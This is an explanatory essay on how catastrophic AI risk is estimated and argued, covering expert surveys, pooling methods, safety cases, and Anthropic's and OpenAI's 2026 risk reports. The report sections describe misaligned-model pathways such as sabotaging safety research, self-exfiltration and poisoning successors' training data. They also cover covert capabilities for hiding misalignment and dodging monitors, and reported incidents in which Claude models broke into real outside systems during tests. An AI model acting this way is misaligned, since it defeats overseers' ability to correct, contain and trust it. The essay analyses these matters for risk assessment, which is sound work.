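Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, report far higher probabilities for a much nearer date. Their Delphi study, whose ranking of concerns was discussed earlier, covered 272 experts and 24 categories of risk. It ran rounds in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people judged each one. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each level was over the next five years.

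The experts estimated that if nobody added safeguards specific to AI, 18 of the 24 risks would each have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. Even if governments and companies made cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, the experts put every category at 5% or more.

The five-year probability of 21.5% and the 0.38% chance by 2100 differ mainly because they are about different events. If they were about the same event, the chance by 2100 would be the higher of the two, because a longer period gives a disaster more time to happen. Saeri and colleagues define a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, a financial loss of at least $100 billion, or comparable harm of another kind, such as power cuts across several countries or a "total surveillance state". A million people are about one in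 8,000 of those alive, and $100 billion is roughly ten times what the NotPetya worm cost.

| Group | Event | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| Sceptics, 2023 | Extinction or near-permanent collapse | 2100 | 0.12% (median) |
| Concerned group, 2023 | Extinction or near-permanent collapse | 2100 | 20% (median) |
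| Delphi panel, 2025 | A million deaths, $100 billion lost or comparable harm, from dangerous capabilities | 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |

The definition may not explain the whole difference. Saeri and colleagues cite forecasting tournament estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for a catastrophe that kills about 800 million people by 2030. Some of the remaining gap probably comes from who answered the survey. Saeri and colleagues chose specialists in AI risk, who had no record as forecasters, and they acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their peers.

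Using means instead of medians also matters. If 80 out of 100 experts give a risk a 2% probability and the other 20 give it 75%, the median is 2% and the mean is 16.6%. Saeri and colleagues found that their experts disagreed most about extreme outcomes, where a worried minority has the most effect on the mean.

Readers also cannot add the 24 figures together, because the categories overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon fits at least two of them. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%, but overlapping risks are not independent. The experts did not estimate the total.

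The study is more useful for comparing risks, which was its purpose, though the comparisons are rough. The 95% interval for dangerous capabilities (16.9% to 26.4%) overlaps with the one for the centralisation of power (12.1% to 24.8%, with a mean of 18%). The results also depend on the thresholds the researchers chose. They first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion after a pilot test with six people. This left a gap in the scale, so an expert who expected a $50 billion loss had no level to choose.

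### Combining experts who disagree

The sceptics' initial median was 0.1% and the concerned group's was 25%. An assessor who wants a single number must decide how to combine them. The simple average is about 12.6%. Another method takes the geometric mean of the odds, where odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The two medians correspond to odds of 1 to 999 and 1 to 3, whose geometric mean is √(1/999 × 1/3), or about 1 to 55. That is a probability of 1.8%, about a seventh of the simple average.

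Averaging is reasonable if the assessor thinks one group is right but has no idea which. If the risk is equally likely to be 25% or 0.1%, the overall risk is about 12.6%. The same reasoning applies when allowing for a flaw in a safety argument. The geometric mean is more reasonable if both groups are measuring the same thing badly and each is wrong by some unknown factor.

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests logarithmic pooling for experts who have studied the same evidence. With two equally weighted experts and a yes-or-no question, this is the geometric mean of the odds. One advantage is that the result is the same whether new evidence arrives before or after pooling. Suppose researchers discover something ten times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. Each group's odds of catastrophe rise tenfold, which brings their probabilities to about 1%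 and 77%, and the geometric mean of the odds gives 15%. An assessor who pooled first would also get 15%. Simple averaging gives 39% if the groups update first and 59% if the assessor pools first.

One extreme answer can dominate the geometric mean of the odds. If nine experts say 5% and a tenth says one in a billion, the average is 4.5%, but the geometric mean of the odds gives about 0.9%. An expert who says catastrophe is impossible reduces the result to zero.

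Many researchers use the median, which extreme answers hardly affect. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, the median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's on the questions that have resolved. But when opinion splits into two camps, the median depends on whom the organisers invite. With 12 sceptics and ten concerned participants, it would fall among the sceptics' forecasts. Replacing two of the sceptics with concerned participants would move it to the other camp's.

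Another option is to report the range of expert estimates instead of a single probability. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* takes several reviewers' estimates of the probability of each step in one argument that AI will seize power, and fits a distribution to them. The median reviewer's estimates imply a 9.15% chance of existential catastrophe. In the fitted distribution, about 10% of experts would put the chance above 17%, and about 5% above 27%. The distribution shows how much the experts disagree, but not whether any of them has good evidence.

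### Belief and plausibility

Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that a single probability mixes up randomness and ignorance. He imagines someone who has seen only three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. They might put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3, since one of the three faces they have seen has a star.

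But only one of the six faces is known to have a star, so the evidence for a star is 1/6, which Lohn calls *belief*. Two faces are known to be blank, so the *plausibility* of a star, meaning the share of faces where the evidence has not excluded one, is 4/6. The gap of 3/6 between belief and plausibility is ignorance about the three hidden faces. Turning the die over to see them would close the gap, but the roll would still be random.

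Lohn describes an expert's view of AI risk with three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. He converts them into a probability by dividing the first number by the sum of the first two. The triplets (0.25, 0.75, 0) and (0.001, 0.003, 0.996) both give 0.25.

Someone with the first triplet claims to know everything relevant and sees a one-in-four chance, so belief and plausibility are both 25%. Someone with the second has almost no evidence either way, with a belief of 0.1% and a plausibility of 99.7%. A policymaker who heard "25%" from both could not tell these views apart. One serious experiment could completely change the second person's mind but might not affect the first person's at all.

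Lohn also shows that the sceptics and the concerned group could have given probabilities 250 times apart while having exactly the same belief in catastrophe, 0.05%, if they differed only over the evidence against it. Neither group was asked for a belief figure, and Lohn thinks their stated reasons suggest that their beliefs did differ.

The two triplets give the same probability only because Lohn's conversion leaves out ignorance. If an assessor instead split the ignorance equally between catastrophe and no catastrophe, the first triplet would still give 25%, but the second would give about 50%. For the die, the same split gives 5/12, or 42%, instead of 1/3. The evidence alone doesn't determine which conversion is right.

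Combining experts' judgements in this form is no easier than combining their probabilities. Suppose two experts with independent evidence assign 15% and 20% belief to catastrophe. If they assign the rest to ignorance, their combined belief in catastrophe is 32%, higher than either alone, because each adds some evidence for catastrophe and neither has any against it. If they instead assign the rest to no catastrophe, the combined belief is 4.2% under Dempster's rule, which discards the part where the experts contradict each other. Under Yager's rule, which counts the contradiction as ignorance, belief is 3% and plausibility is 32%.

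Dempster's rule can also produce absurd results. In an example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and another is 99% sure that the patient has concussion, but each gives a 1% chance to a brain tumour. Combining their opinions with the rule makes a tumour certain, because it is the only diagnosis both doctors consider possible.

Lohn acknowledges that the methods can give strange and conflicting results, and that experts may be less accurate with belief and plausibility than with probability because they have had less practice. He proposes that policymakers keep asking for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one.

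### Intervals, and what a decision needs

A probability interval is a simpler way to show ignorance. An assessor could report that the probability is between 0.1% and 25%, without favouring any value in that range, instead of choosing between 12.6% and 1.8%. Belief and plausibility sometimes serve as the ends of such an interval, but Lohn warns that they may not when the experts' evidence conflicts.

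An obvious objection to using an interval is that a developer still has to decide whether to release the model, and an interval doesn't settle that decision. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and would halve the chance of a $100 billion catastrophe. Judged by expected losses alone, the safeguard is worth buying if the chance of catastrophe without it is above 2%. An estimate of 12.6% would therefore justify buying it and an estimate of 1.8% would not, while the interval is consistent with either decision. Any rule for choosing, such as planning for the top of the range, gives some possibilities more weight than others, so a critic could reasonably argue that the assessor has only postponed the choice of a number.

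Defenders of intervals can reply that many decisions don't need a single number. If the safeguard cost $1 million, it would be worth buying at any chance above 1 in 50,000, so the sceptics and the concerned group could both support it. One participant classed as a sceptic in the institute's follow-up thought policy should be the same for a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying as for a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high". When the answer does change within the interval, reporting the whole range shows the people responsible that their decision depends on something nobody knows. If they were given only a single number, the pooling method would settle the choice without their seeing it. With the whole range, they can look for evidence, choose a reversible step, or adopt an open rule for deciding when probabilities are in dispute.

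### The case against giving a number

Some critics would rather not state a probability of doom, or "p(doom)". Breakthrough Journal distrusts seemingly precise figures for the risk and wants warnings to spell out a pathway to catastrophe. It points to a 2025 RAND study of how AI might cause extinction. RAND ruled out nuclear war because there are too few warheads to kill everyone, but found it plausible that AI could secretly produce enough powerful greenhouse gas to do so. The journal asks why an AI that could secretly take over that much industry couldn't also make more warheads. A probability based on such scenarios would depend on assumptions that most readers never see.

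The journal also objects that the focus on extinction distracts from disasters that would kill hundreds of millions. Terje Aven, a former president of the Society for Risk Analysis, goes further in remarks that Lohn quotes. He would replace probability with uncertainty in the definition of risk. The evidence from elicitation gives these critics some support. Months of work on p(doom) have produced estimates that differ by a factor of more than 100 and barely change after discussion, and nobody can check them.

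People who refuse to give a number still make judgements about likelihood. Breakthrough Journal calls extinction scenarios "far fetched" and some other catastrophes "plausible". Actions also imply estimates. A developer that accepts the figures in the billion-dollar example but rejects the safeguard is acting as though the chance of catastrophe were below 2%.

The critics could rightly answer that the developer's decision doesn't reveal a precise probability, because the developer may have other reasons for it, such as a shortage of money or doubts about whether the safeguard works. An implicit estimate also doesn't show that an explicit one would be accurate. But a stated number is easier to examine, as Halstead and Righetti argue about risk models, and examining it means asking about the pathways and assumptions that Breakthrough Journal emphasizes.

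## Safety cases and company risk reports

Developers can let others examine their pathways and assumptions by writing a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, and industries from carmaking to healthcare have since adopted them. Anthropic now publishes arguments of this kind about its own models, and OpenAI says it has introduced safety cases too. Both companies choose the evidence and reach the verdict themselves, so how far their arguments can be trusted depends heavily on how well outsiders can check them.

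### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and proposes safety cases as one way to do this. A safety case contains a claim, a stated use, evidence, an argument and assumptions.

A hypothetical company wants an AI agent to answer customers' emails. The claim is that the agent will very rarely leak personal data. The stated use limits this claim to answering emails, with access to one customer's file at a time. The evidence is that none of 10,000 test emails, some from people trying to trick the agent, produced a leak. The argument connecting this evidence to the claim is that the agent can reveal only what it can open, it can open only one file at a time, and the tests suggest that it seldom sends that file to the wrong person. The assumptions are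 what the argument needs but the evidence doesn't cover, such as that the access controls work and that real customers write much as the testers did. If the company later lets the agent open every file, the test results will still be true, but the argument can no longer rely on the one-file limit.

A risk model of the same agent would estimate how many leaks to expect each year. A checklist would record whether the company had run tests and set access controls, and the company could complete it even if the tests were useless. In a safety case, the company has to explain why these tests and controls are enough. It can use a risk model as part of the evidence, but it can reach a conclusion without giving a probability.

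AI developers' safety cases sometimes leave out the argument connecting the evidence to the safety claim. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point to a published template that links evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. A reader of such a case cannot see why a system's poor score on hacking puzzles should mean that real networks are safe from it.

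### Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, is 186 pages long and covers misalignment, the automation of AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Its most formal argument is about misalignment in Mythos 5 and an unreleased model, Model 2, as they stood on 15 July. Anthropic considered Model 2 slightly more capable overall.

Anthropic is worried about a model that has wide access inside an organisation and uses it to tamper with systems or decisions, making a later catastrophe more likely. It lists eight pathways:

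1. doing deliberately poor work across safety research;
2. sabotaging particular safety projects;
3. planting weaknesses in code that later misaligned models could use;
4. corrupting the training data of later models;
5. copying itself out of the company and operating on its own;
6. running inside the company's systems for a long time without permission;
7. undermining research at other major AI developers;
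8. undermining decisions in major governments.

The quantity Anthropic tries to bound is the expected catastrophic harm from misaligned models that nobody stops. It separates harm that somebody engineers deliberately from harm that arises naturally, and it separates natural harm through the eight pathways from natural harm through any other route. It then divides the harm through the eight pathways by type of misalignment. Known misalignment is behaviour that Anthropic has already seen. Unknown pervasive misalignment would show up across many kinds of input, and unknown context-dependent misalignment only in particular situations. In words, the expected harm from each type is:

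chance that the misalignment exists × harm it would do if unchecked × chance that nobody checks it in time

For known misalignment, the first factor is high because Anthropic has examples of it, so the argument relies on the other two being low. For unknown pervasive misalignment, Anthropic does not rate the harm and considers it only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated, so the argument depends almost entirely on such misalignment being very unlikely. Eight claims support these ratings.

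| Claim | Anthropic's conclusion | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Discussed below |
| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Observed misbehaviour seems to come from trying to do a task well |
| 3 | Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Earlier models, training experiments and alignment tests showed no natural case |
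| 4 | Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low | A model would have to get too many things right to cause a catastrophe |
| 5 | Harm from known or context-dependent misalignment is likely to be mitigated | A model would probably try more than once, and monitoring would catch an attempt |
| 6 | Harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is somewhat likely to be mitigated | Little; Anthropic relies mainly on Claim 3 |
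| 7 | The list of threats is sufficient | A careful search for other routes |
| 8 | Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | Few people would have both the means and a motive |

Claim 7, about two pages long, is Anthropic's answer to the completeness problem. A careful search that finds no further pathways is some evidence that the list of eight is complete. But the Hugging Face attack does not fit any of the eight well, because the agents did not appear to be trying to weaken safety research or a government.

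The support for Claim 3 includes experiments in which Anthropic deliberately trained models to be misaligned. The resulting misbehaviour was not subtle, so Anthropic reasons that it would notice accidental misalignment on that scale. Anthropic says the Hugging Face incident has made it less confident of this.

### How much rests on Claim 1

Anthropic uses "covert capabilities" to mean a model's ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that people use to evaluate and restrain it. A model with strong covert capabilities could plan and act against its developer without being detected.

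Several of the other claims rely on the same inference, that a certain kind of misalignment is probably absent because Anthropic has not seen it and models are unlikely to be able to hide it. If models can hide it, Anthropic would see no sign of it whether or not it was there.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 10% chance of being severely misaligned before any checks, and that a sound model always passes them. If a misaligned model cannot hide the problem and the checks miss it 5% of the time, a clean result lowers the probability of misalignment to about 0.6%. If a misaligned model can hide the problem perfectly, the probability stays at 10% after a clean result.

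Suppose there is a 20% chance that a misaligned model could hide its misalignment. A misaligned model would then pass the checks 24% of the time, and the probability of misalignment after a clean result would be 2.6%, more than four times as high as if hiding were impossible. Even if the checks caught every misalignment that the model wasn't hiding, the probability would fall only to 2.2%. Halving the chance that the model can hide would lower it to 1.6%. A developer would therefore learn more by testing Claim 1 than by collecting more clean results.

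Claim 5 has the same weakness. If monitoring catches 30% of harmful actions, a model that makes ten attempts has a 97% chance of being caught at least once, but only if every attempt is equally likely to be seen. A model that could identify which actions were unmonitored could limit all ten attempts to those. So if Claim 1 is false, misalignment is more likely and the safeguards are less likely to stop it. An assessor who multiplied the probability of misalignment by the probability that the safeguards fail, as if the two were independent, would greatly underestimate the risk.

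Other parts of the argument depend less on Claim 1. Claim 8 is partly about human motives, and Claim 4 relies on current models being too unreliable to complete a long and difficult plan. But if a model could hide how capable it was, Claim 4 would be in doubt too.

Anthropic admits four limitations. Models might have stronger covert capabilities or recognise tests more often than it believes, their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. At least the first two bear directly on Claim 1. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports that Anthropic also admits models may have a better understanding of how people monitor them than researchers think. These admissions help a critic, but a list of limitations does not show how far the final rating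 allows for them.

The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment. An AI reviewer can catch inconsistencies in a document this long, but if Claim 1 is false, Claude's approval provides very little assurance.

### From "very low" to "low"

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) described the risk from Anthropic's models in summer 2025 as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic again rated misalignment risk "very low" in February 2026. In August it raised the rating to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic added that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low".

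Readers can infer from the change that Anthropic thinks the risk has gone up, but not what it was originally or whether it has doubled or risen a hundredfold. The two ratings are also easy to confuse. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the system card for Mythos 5 because the executive summary described the alignment risk as "low" and a later section called it "very low". Somebody would probably have noticed the discrepancy before publication if the two passages had given probabilities of 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000.

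People can interpret the same description of likelihood very differently. In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the senior officials responsible, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has since defined "very unlikely" as a probability of 10% or less. Suppose one reader of Anthropic's report takes "very unlikely" in Claim 3 to mean 10%, another takes it to mean 1 in 10,000, and both think there is a 40% chance that the harm goes unmitigated. The first reader gets a 4% risk of unmitigated harm from pervasive misalignment and the second gets 1 in 25,000. Their estimates differ by a factor of 1,000, even though both readers could agree with every sentence of the report.

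Anthropic could reasonably reply that numbers would look too precise and that words can still show the direction of change. But a developer could avoid most of the ambiguity by defining each word as a broad range of probabilities, such as 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 for "low".

Later events raised doubts about the February rating. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Anthropic disclosed three cases on 30 July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth in August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR. That incident dated from January 2026, so the clean record behind the "very low" risk rating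 was already wrong when Anthropic issued the rating in February.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. This is reassuring, but four known cases are a weak test of a search method, because one that catches only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. The method also relies on Claude to report misbehaviour by Claude.

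METR's reviews in October and November 2026 still dealt with the August report, which by then described an outdated set of models. The report's cut-off date was 15 July, a month before publication, so it did not cover Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released after the cut-off.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

The Hugging Face incident happened while OpenAI was testing its models, so a safety case written just before release would have come too late to prevent it. In September 2026 OpenAI described how a developer might make a safety case for training a new model, and called this an aspiration. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator thezvi thought full implementation would be "miles ahead" of current practice but was unsure it would be enough.

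Two months later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the company's new processes and set out three stages of development. A model needs to pass a safety review to move from one stage to the next.

| Stage | What the model does | What OpenAI mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Trains and takes tests in isolated environments | Containment and monitoring, while alignment is uncertain |
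| Internal deployment | Does practical work for OpenAI's staff | Monitoring of all uses that involve tools, with more weight on alignment |
| External deployment | Becomes available to the public or to other organisations | Alignment and controls built into the product |

At each stage, the evidence has to show that the safeguards together are sufficient for the model's abilities and access. During research, OpenAI tests its containment by having teams of its strongest models try to escape. During training and before deployment, it also measures how reliably monitors can detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

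The order is sensible, because developers know least about a model while they are still training it. But the safety case for the research stage has to cover a model that does not yet exist. The developer can test the containment in advance only against earlier models, so it has to assume that the new one will not be much better at escaping. It also has to assume that the earlier models are really trying to escape during the tests. A misaligned model that found a way out might not report it, so OpenAI also needs something like Anthropic's Claim 1.

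OpenAI states that its decisions "may be reviewed" with an internal advisory group and overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Both bodies are part of OpenAI's own organisation, and the word "may" leaves open which decisions they will see.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, have since proposed a similar duty for the whole industry. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they want developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass an agreed level of capability. For the first level, the criteria would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text. But its published scores come from its internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them. Its chief scientist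 also accepts that the scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. A developer's own figures could therefore determine when it had to produce a safety case. The proposal does not settle who would enforce the limits.

### What safety engineers find missing

Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, make a more basic criticism, that AI safety cases usually start too late. In older industries, engineers begin the safety case when they begin the design, and keep revising it until they retire the system. Most work on safety cases for frontier AI covers only the decision to deploy, so the argument for safety is that nobody found anything wrong with the finished model. Aircraft engineers test engines by simulating bird strikes, but the main reason to trust an engine is the long series of design decisions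 made before the test. In AI, such decisions could include keeping dangerous material out of the training data, or rejecting a design whose reasoning people cannot read.

AI developers could reply that nobody can calculate from a training plan whether a model will deceive people, while an aircraft engineer can calculate how strong a blade must be. Careful decisions early in development are therefore weaker evidence of safety for a model than for an engine. This is a good reason to expect an AI safety case to provide less confidence, but it doesn't justify leaving those decisions out. The criticism applies less to Anthropic's August report than to many academic templates, because Anthropic's argument covers how it trained the models and what they do inside the company.

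A failure at Anthropic shows why a safety case needs maintenance. In May 2025, the company first deployed models with filters meant to stop the models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not cover contractors' conversations until April 2026. Nobody noticed for eleven months, and in August Anthropic downgraded a verdict it had reached in February. Filters that work well in tests do nothing for conversations they are not applied to, so an engineer would have wanted regular checks that they were running.

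Feakins and colleagues also disagree with AI researchers about the role of the organisation. Hilton and colleagues have proposed separate safety cases for different parts of development, which Feakins and colleagues read as implying that arguments about a company's culture matter only for less capable systems. They think such arguments probably matter more for more capable systems, because people who work with a powerful and opaque model depend more on careful management. The warnings that OpenAI missed before the Hugging Face attack support this view. Feakins and colleagues also object to splitting up the safety case, because the parts of development affect one another. OpenAI's three stages could have this problem, since a flaw that looks harmless in an isolated research environment may matter a great deal once the model has tools.

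### Arguing towards a conclusion

Someone whose job is to write a safety case tends to look for reasons the system is safe. Greenblatt, who took part in the Hugging Face investigation, has argued that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Safety engineers call this danger "paper safety", where the safety case becomes a formality that confirms what everyone already believes.

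In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed a safety case the year before. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the safety case should have revealed the danger of fuel leaking near a hot pipe. The people who prepared it had assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway. QinetiQ, an independent adviser, had signed off the work without checking it properly.

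Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development, so Greenblatt's objection applies only to bad ones. That is true by their definition, but the people behind the failed Nimrod safety case worked in one of the industries that AI developers are supposed to learn from, and following the method did not prevent the bias.

A possible remedy is to have a separate team write a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, and to judge it alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues are doubtful, because Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. But they point out that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, so the ministry's decision is weak evidence against using both. An opposing team would also have a reason to look for whatever the first team had overlooked.

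### The developer as judge of its own product

A developer that assesses its own model stands to lose money and time if the result is unfavorable. It also decides which tests to run, what counts as passing, who reviews the result and how much the public sees. Bias can therefore affect the outcome even if no one lies.

Anthropic has corrected some claims that were too favourable at first. It published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on the model Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April, and clarified three days later that its testers had attacked one key component of the monitoring system, not all of it. Anthropic also told Congress that the break-ins by Claude were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", a position it later withdrew. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has accepted that the company could have handled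 this better.

Rep. Casar's office, writing for a group of members of Congress, asked Anthropic whether it could confirm that the three disclosed incidents were the only ones. Anthropic's later search showed that there were others.

David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned in autumn 2026. In an essay quoted in thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he wrote that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough" and that rules would not be enough without a change in culture. He knew how OpenAI produced its reports better than almost any outside critic. His essay is a reason to want someone else to check OpenAI's ratings, though it doesn't show that a particular rating was wrong.

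There are also good reasons for developers to write these documents. They know far more about their models than anyone else, and writing out the argument can reveal problems to the people who have to fix them. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed the gap in its filters and raised its own risk rating, although neither helps to sell a model. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Thezvi says he had expected little from such reports but changed his mind after seeing how much unwelcome information this one contained. He added the condition that Anthropic was not "silently omitting the worst of it", which readers cannot check from the report alone.

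### What outside reviewers found

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk documents since the pilot report of October 2025. For the pilot, Anthropic (2025) gave METR and an internal team the passages it had removed from the public version and asked both whether the removals were appropriate. Anthropic then revised the report partly in response to their comments.

The next review followed a similar pattern. METR (2026) reviewed a February report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, then a revised draft it received on 3 March. It had five redacted passages, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and its own measurements of the model's abilities. METR later noted that it had also received answers to more than two dozen questions. Apart from METR's own measurements, most of this evidence came from the company under review.

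METR was more critical of the February report's section on automated research. In a May review, it judged that the section did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was low. The low rating had rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic staff, whose answers were far from independent because they worked for the same company and used the same models. METR expected Anthropic to change the public report after the review.

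Anthropic gave METR very different levels of access for its two reviews of the August report. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto its publication. It made no redactions, and METR states that none of the review's conclusions changed during publication.

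A developer's veto over publication can mislead readers even when every published review is honest. Suppose a developer commissions ten reviews and blocks the three that are damning. The public sees only the seven favourable ones. Readers can allow for this only if they know how many reviews the developer commissioned.

Anthropic gave METR a private version of its report and extensive other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any important finding depended on the redacted material. This is better than a veto, because readers know when something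 significant is missing. A developer has little incentive to conclude on its own that its models may already have crossed a warning threshold, especially when it rates the overall risk as low.

Anthropic has announced new terms for independent evaluators, and Jurkovic and colleagues expect these terms to govern METR's future work. Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with continuing access to its systems, could check the premises of a safety case as well as its logic. They could ask for transcripts that a search had left out, or find out whether a filter was running. Anthropic found the fourth break-in just by collecting material for METR to inspect, which suggests how valuable such checks could be. Embedded evaluators would still need the right to publish unwelcome findings and a source of income that the developer could not cut off. They might also grow sympathetic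 to colleagues they saw every day.

In February and March 2026, METR also ran a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. URIBurner's summary, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, describes it as covering whole companies instead of specific models. Reviewers who assess several companies in the same way can see whether one developer rates a risk "low" that another would rate "very low".

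Legal standards could make review less dependent on a developer's goodwill. OpenAI supports two California bills, SB 813 on a system for independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors. The effect of such laws will depend partly on what auditors have to examine. An auditor who checks only whether a developer followed its own procedures could have approved the February rating on automated research, because Anthropic ran its survey. To find the weakness that METR found, the auditor would also have to ask whether 16 employees' opinions were good enough evidence for the claim.

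## Deciding how much risk is acceptable

Even when a risk is accurately rated "low", someone has to decide whether it is low enough for the developer to go ahead. Regulators of nuclear plants and aircraft publish numerical limits. Frontier AI developers mostly choose their own limits and usually define them by what a model can do.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold is an ability that triggers safeguards or a halt when a model reaches it, such as being able to guide a novice through making a known virus. A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm. For example, the limit might be that a model must not raise the yearly chance of an attack killing 1,000 people by more than 1 in 10,000.

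At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. They could define these thresholds by capability or by risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) found that companies seemed to consider whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm but neglect how likely that harm was. It proposes deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds. This means choosing an acceptable level of risk, building a risk model that links capabilities to harm, and finding the capability at which the estimated risk exceeds that level.

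In an example with invented figures, 200 people a year attempt such an attack, and each has a 1 in a million chance of success without AI. A model that explains textbooks raises that chance to 1.2 in a million, which adds 1 in 25,000 to the yearly risk and is below the limit of 1 in 10,000. A model that can troubleshoot laboratory work raises the chance to 3 in a million, which adds 1 in 2,500, four times the limit. The developer would therefore set its capability threshold at laboratory troubleshooting, and a model with that ability would need safeguards that remove at least three-quarters of the added risk.

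Testers can check for troubleshooting ability far more easily than they can measure risk, but the threshold still depends on a guess about the number of attackers. If only 20 people a year attempted an attack, the same model would be within the limit even without safeguards.

Researchers have since built some of the risk models that this approach needs. The cyberattack risk models by Murray, Barrett and colleagues connect benchmark scores to expected damage, so a regulator could choose an acceptable amount of damage and find the score at which an AI model would exceed it. That limit would be subject to every weakness of the risk models, including their reliance on two benchmarks.

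Koessler and colleagues argue that setting a risk threshold in advance makes it harder for a company to decide that whatever risk it later finds is acceptable. A threshold also lets the company treat biological and cyber risks consistently, because it can measure both in expected deaths or dollars. But the company can still lower its risk estimate to stay under the threshold. For this reason, and because the estimates are so unreliable, they recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions without dictating them. They think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the thresholds.

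### Limits in nuclear power and aviation

Many industries use two risk thresholds. A risk above the upper threshold is unacceptable, whatever it would cost to reduce. A risk below the lower one doesn't have to be reduced further. The operator must make any risk in between "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), a principle that comes from Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974. In British nuclear regulation, the upper limit on the risk of death to a member of the public is 1 in 10,000 per plant per year, and the lower one is 1 in a million.

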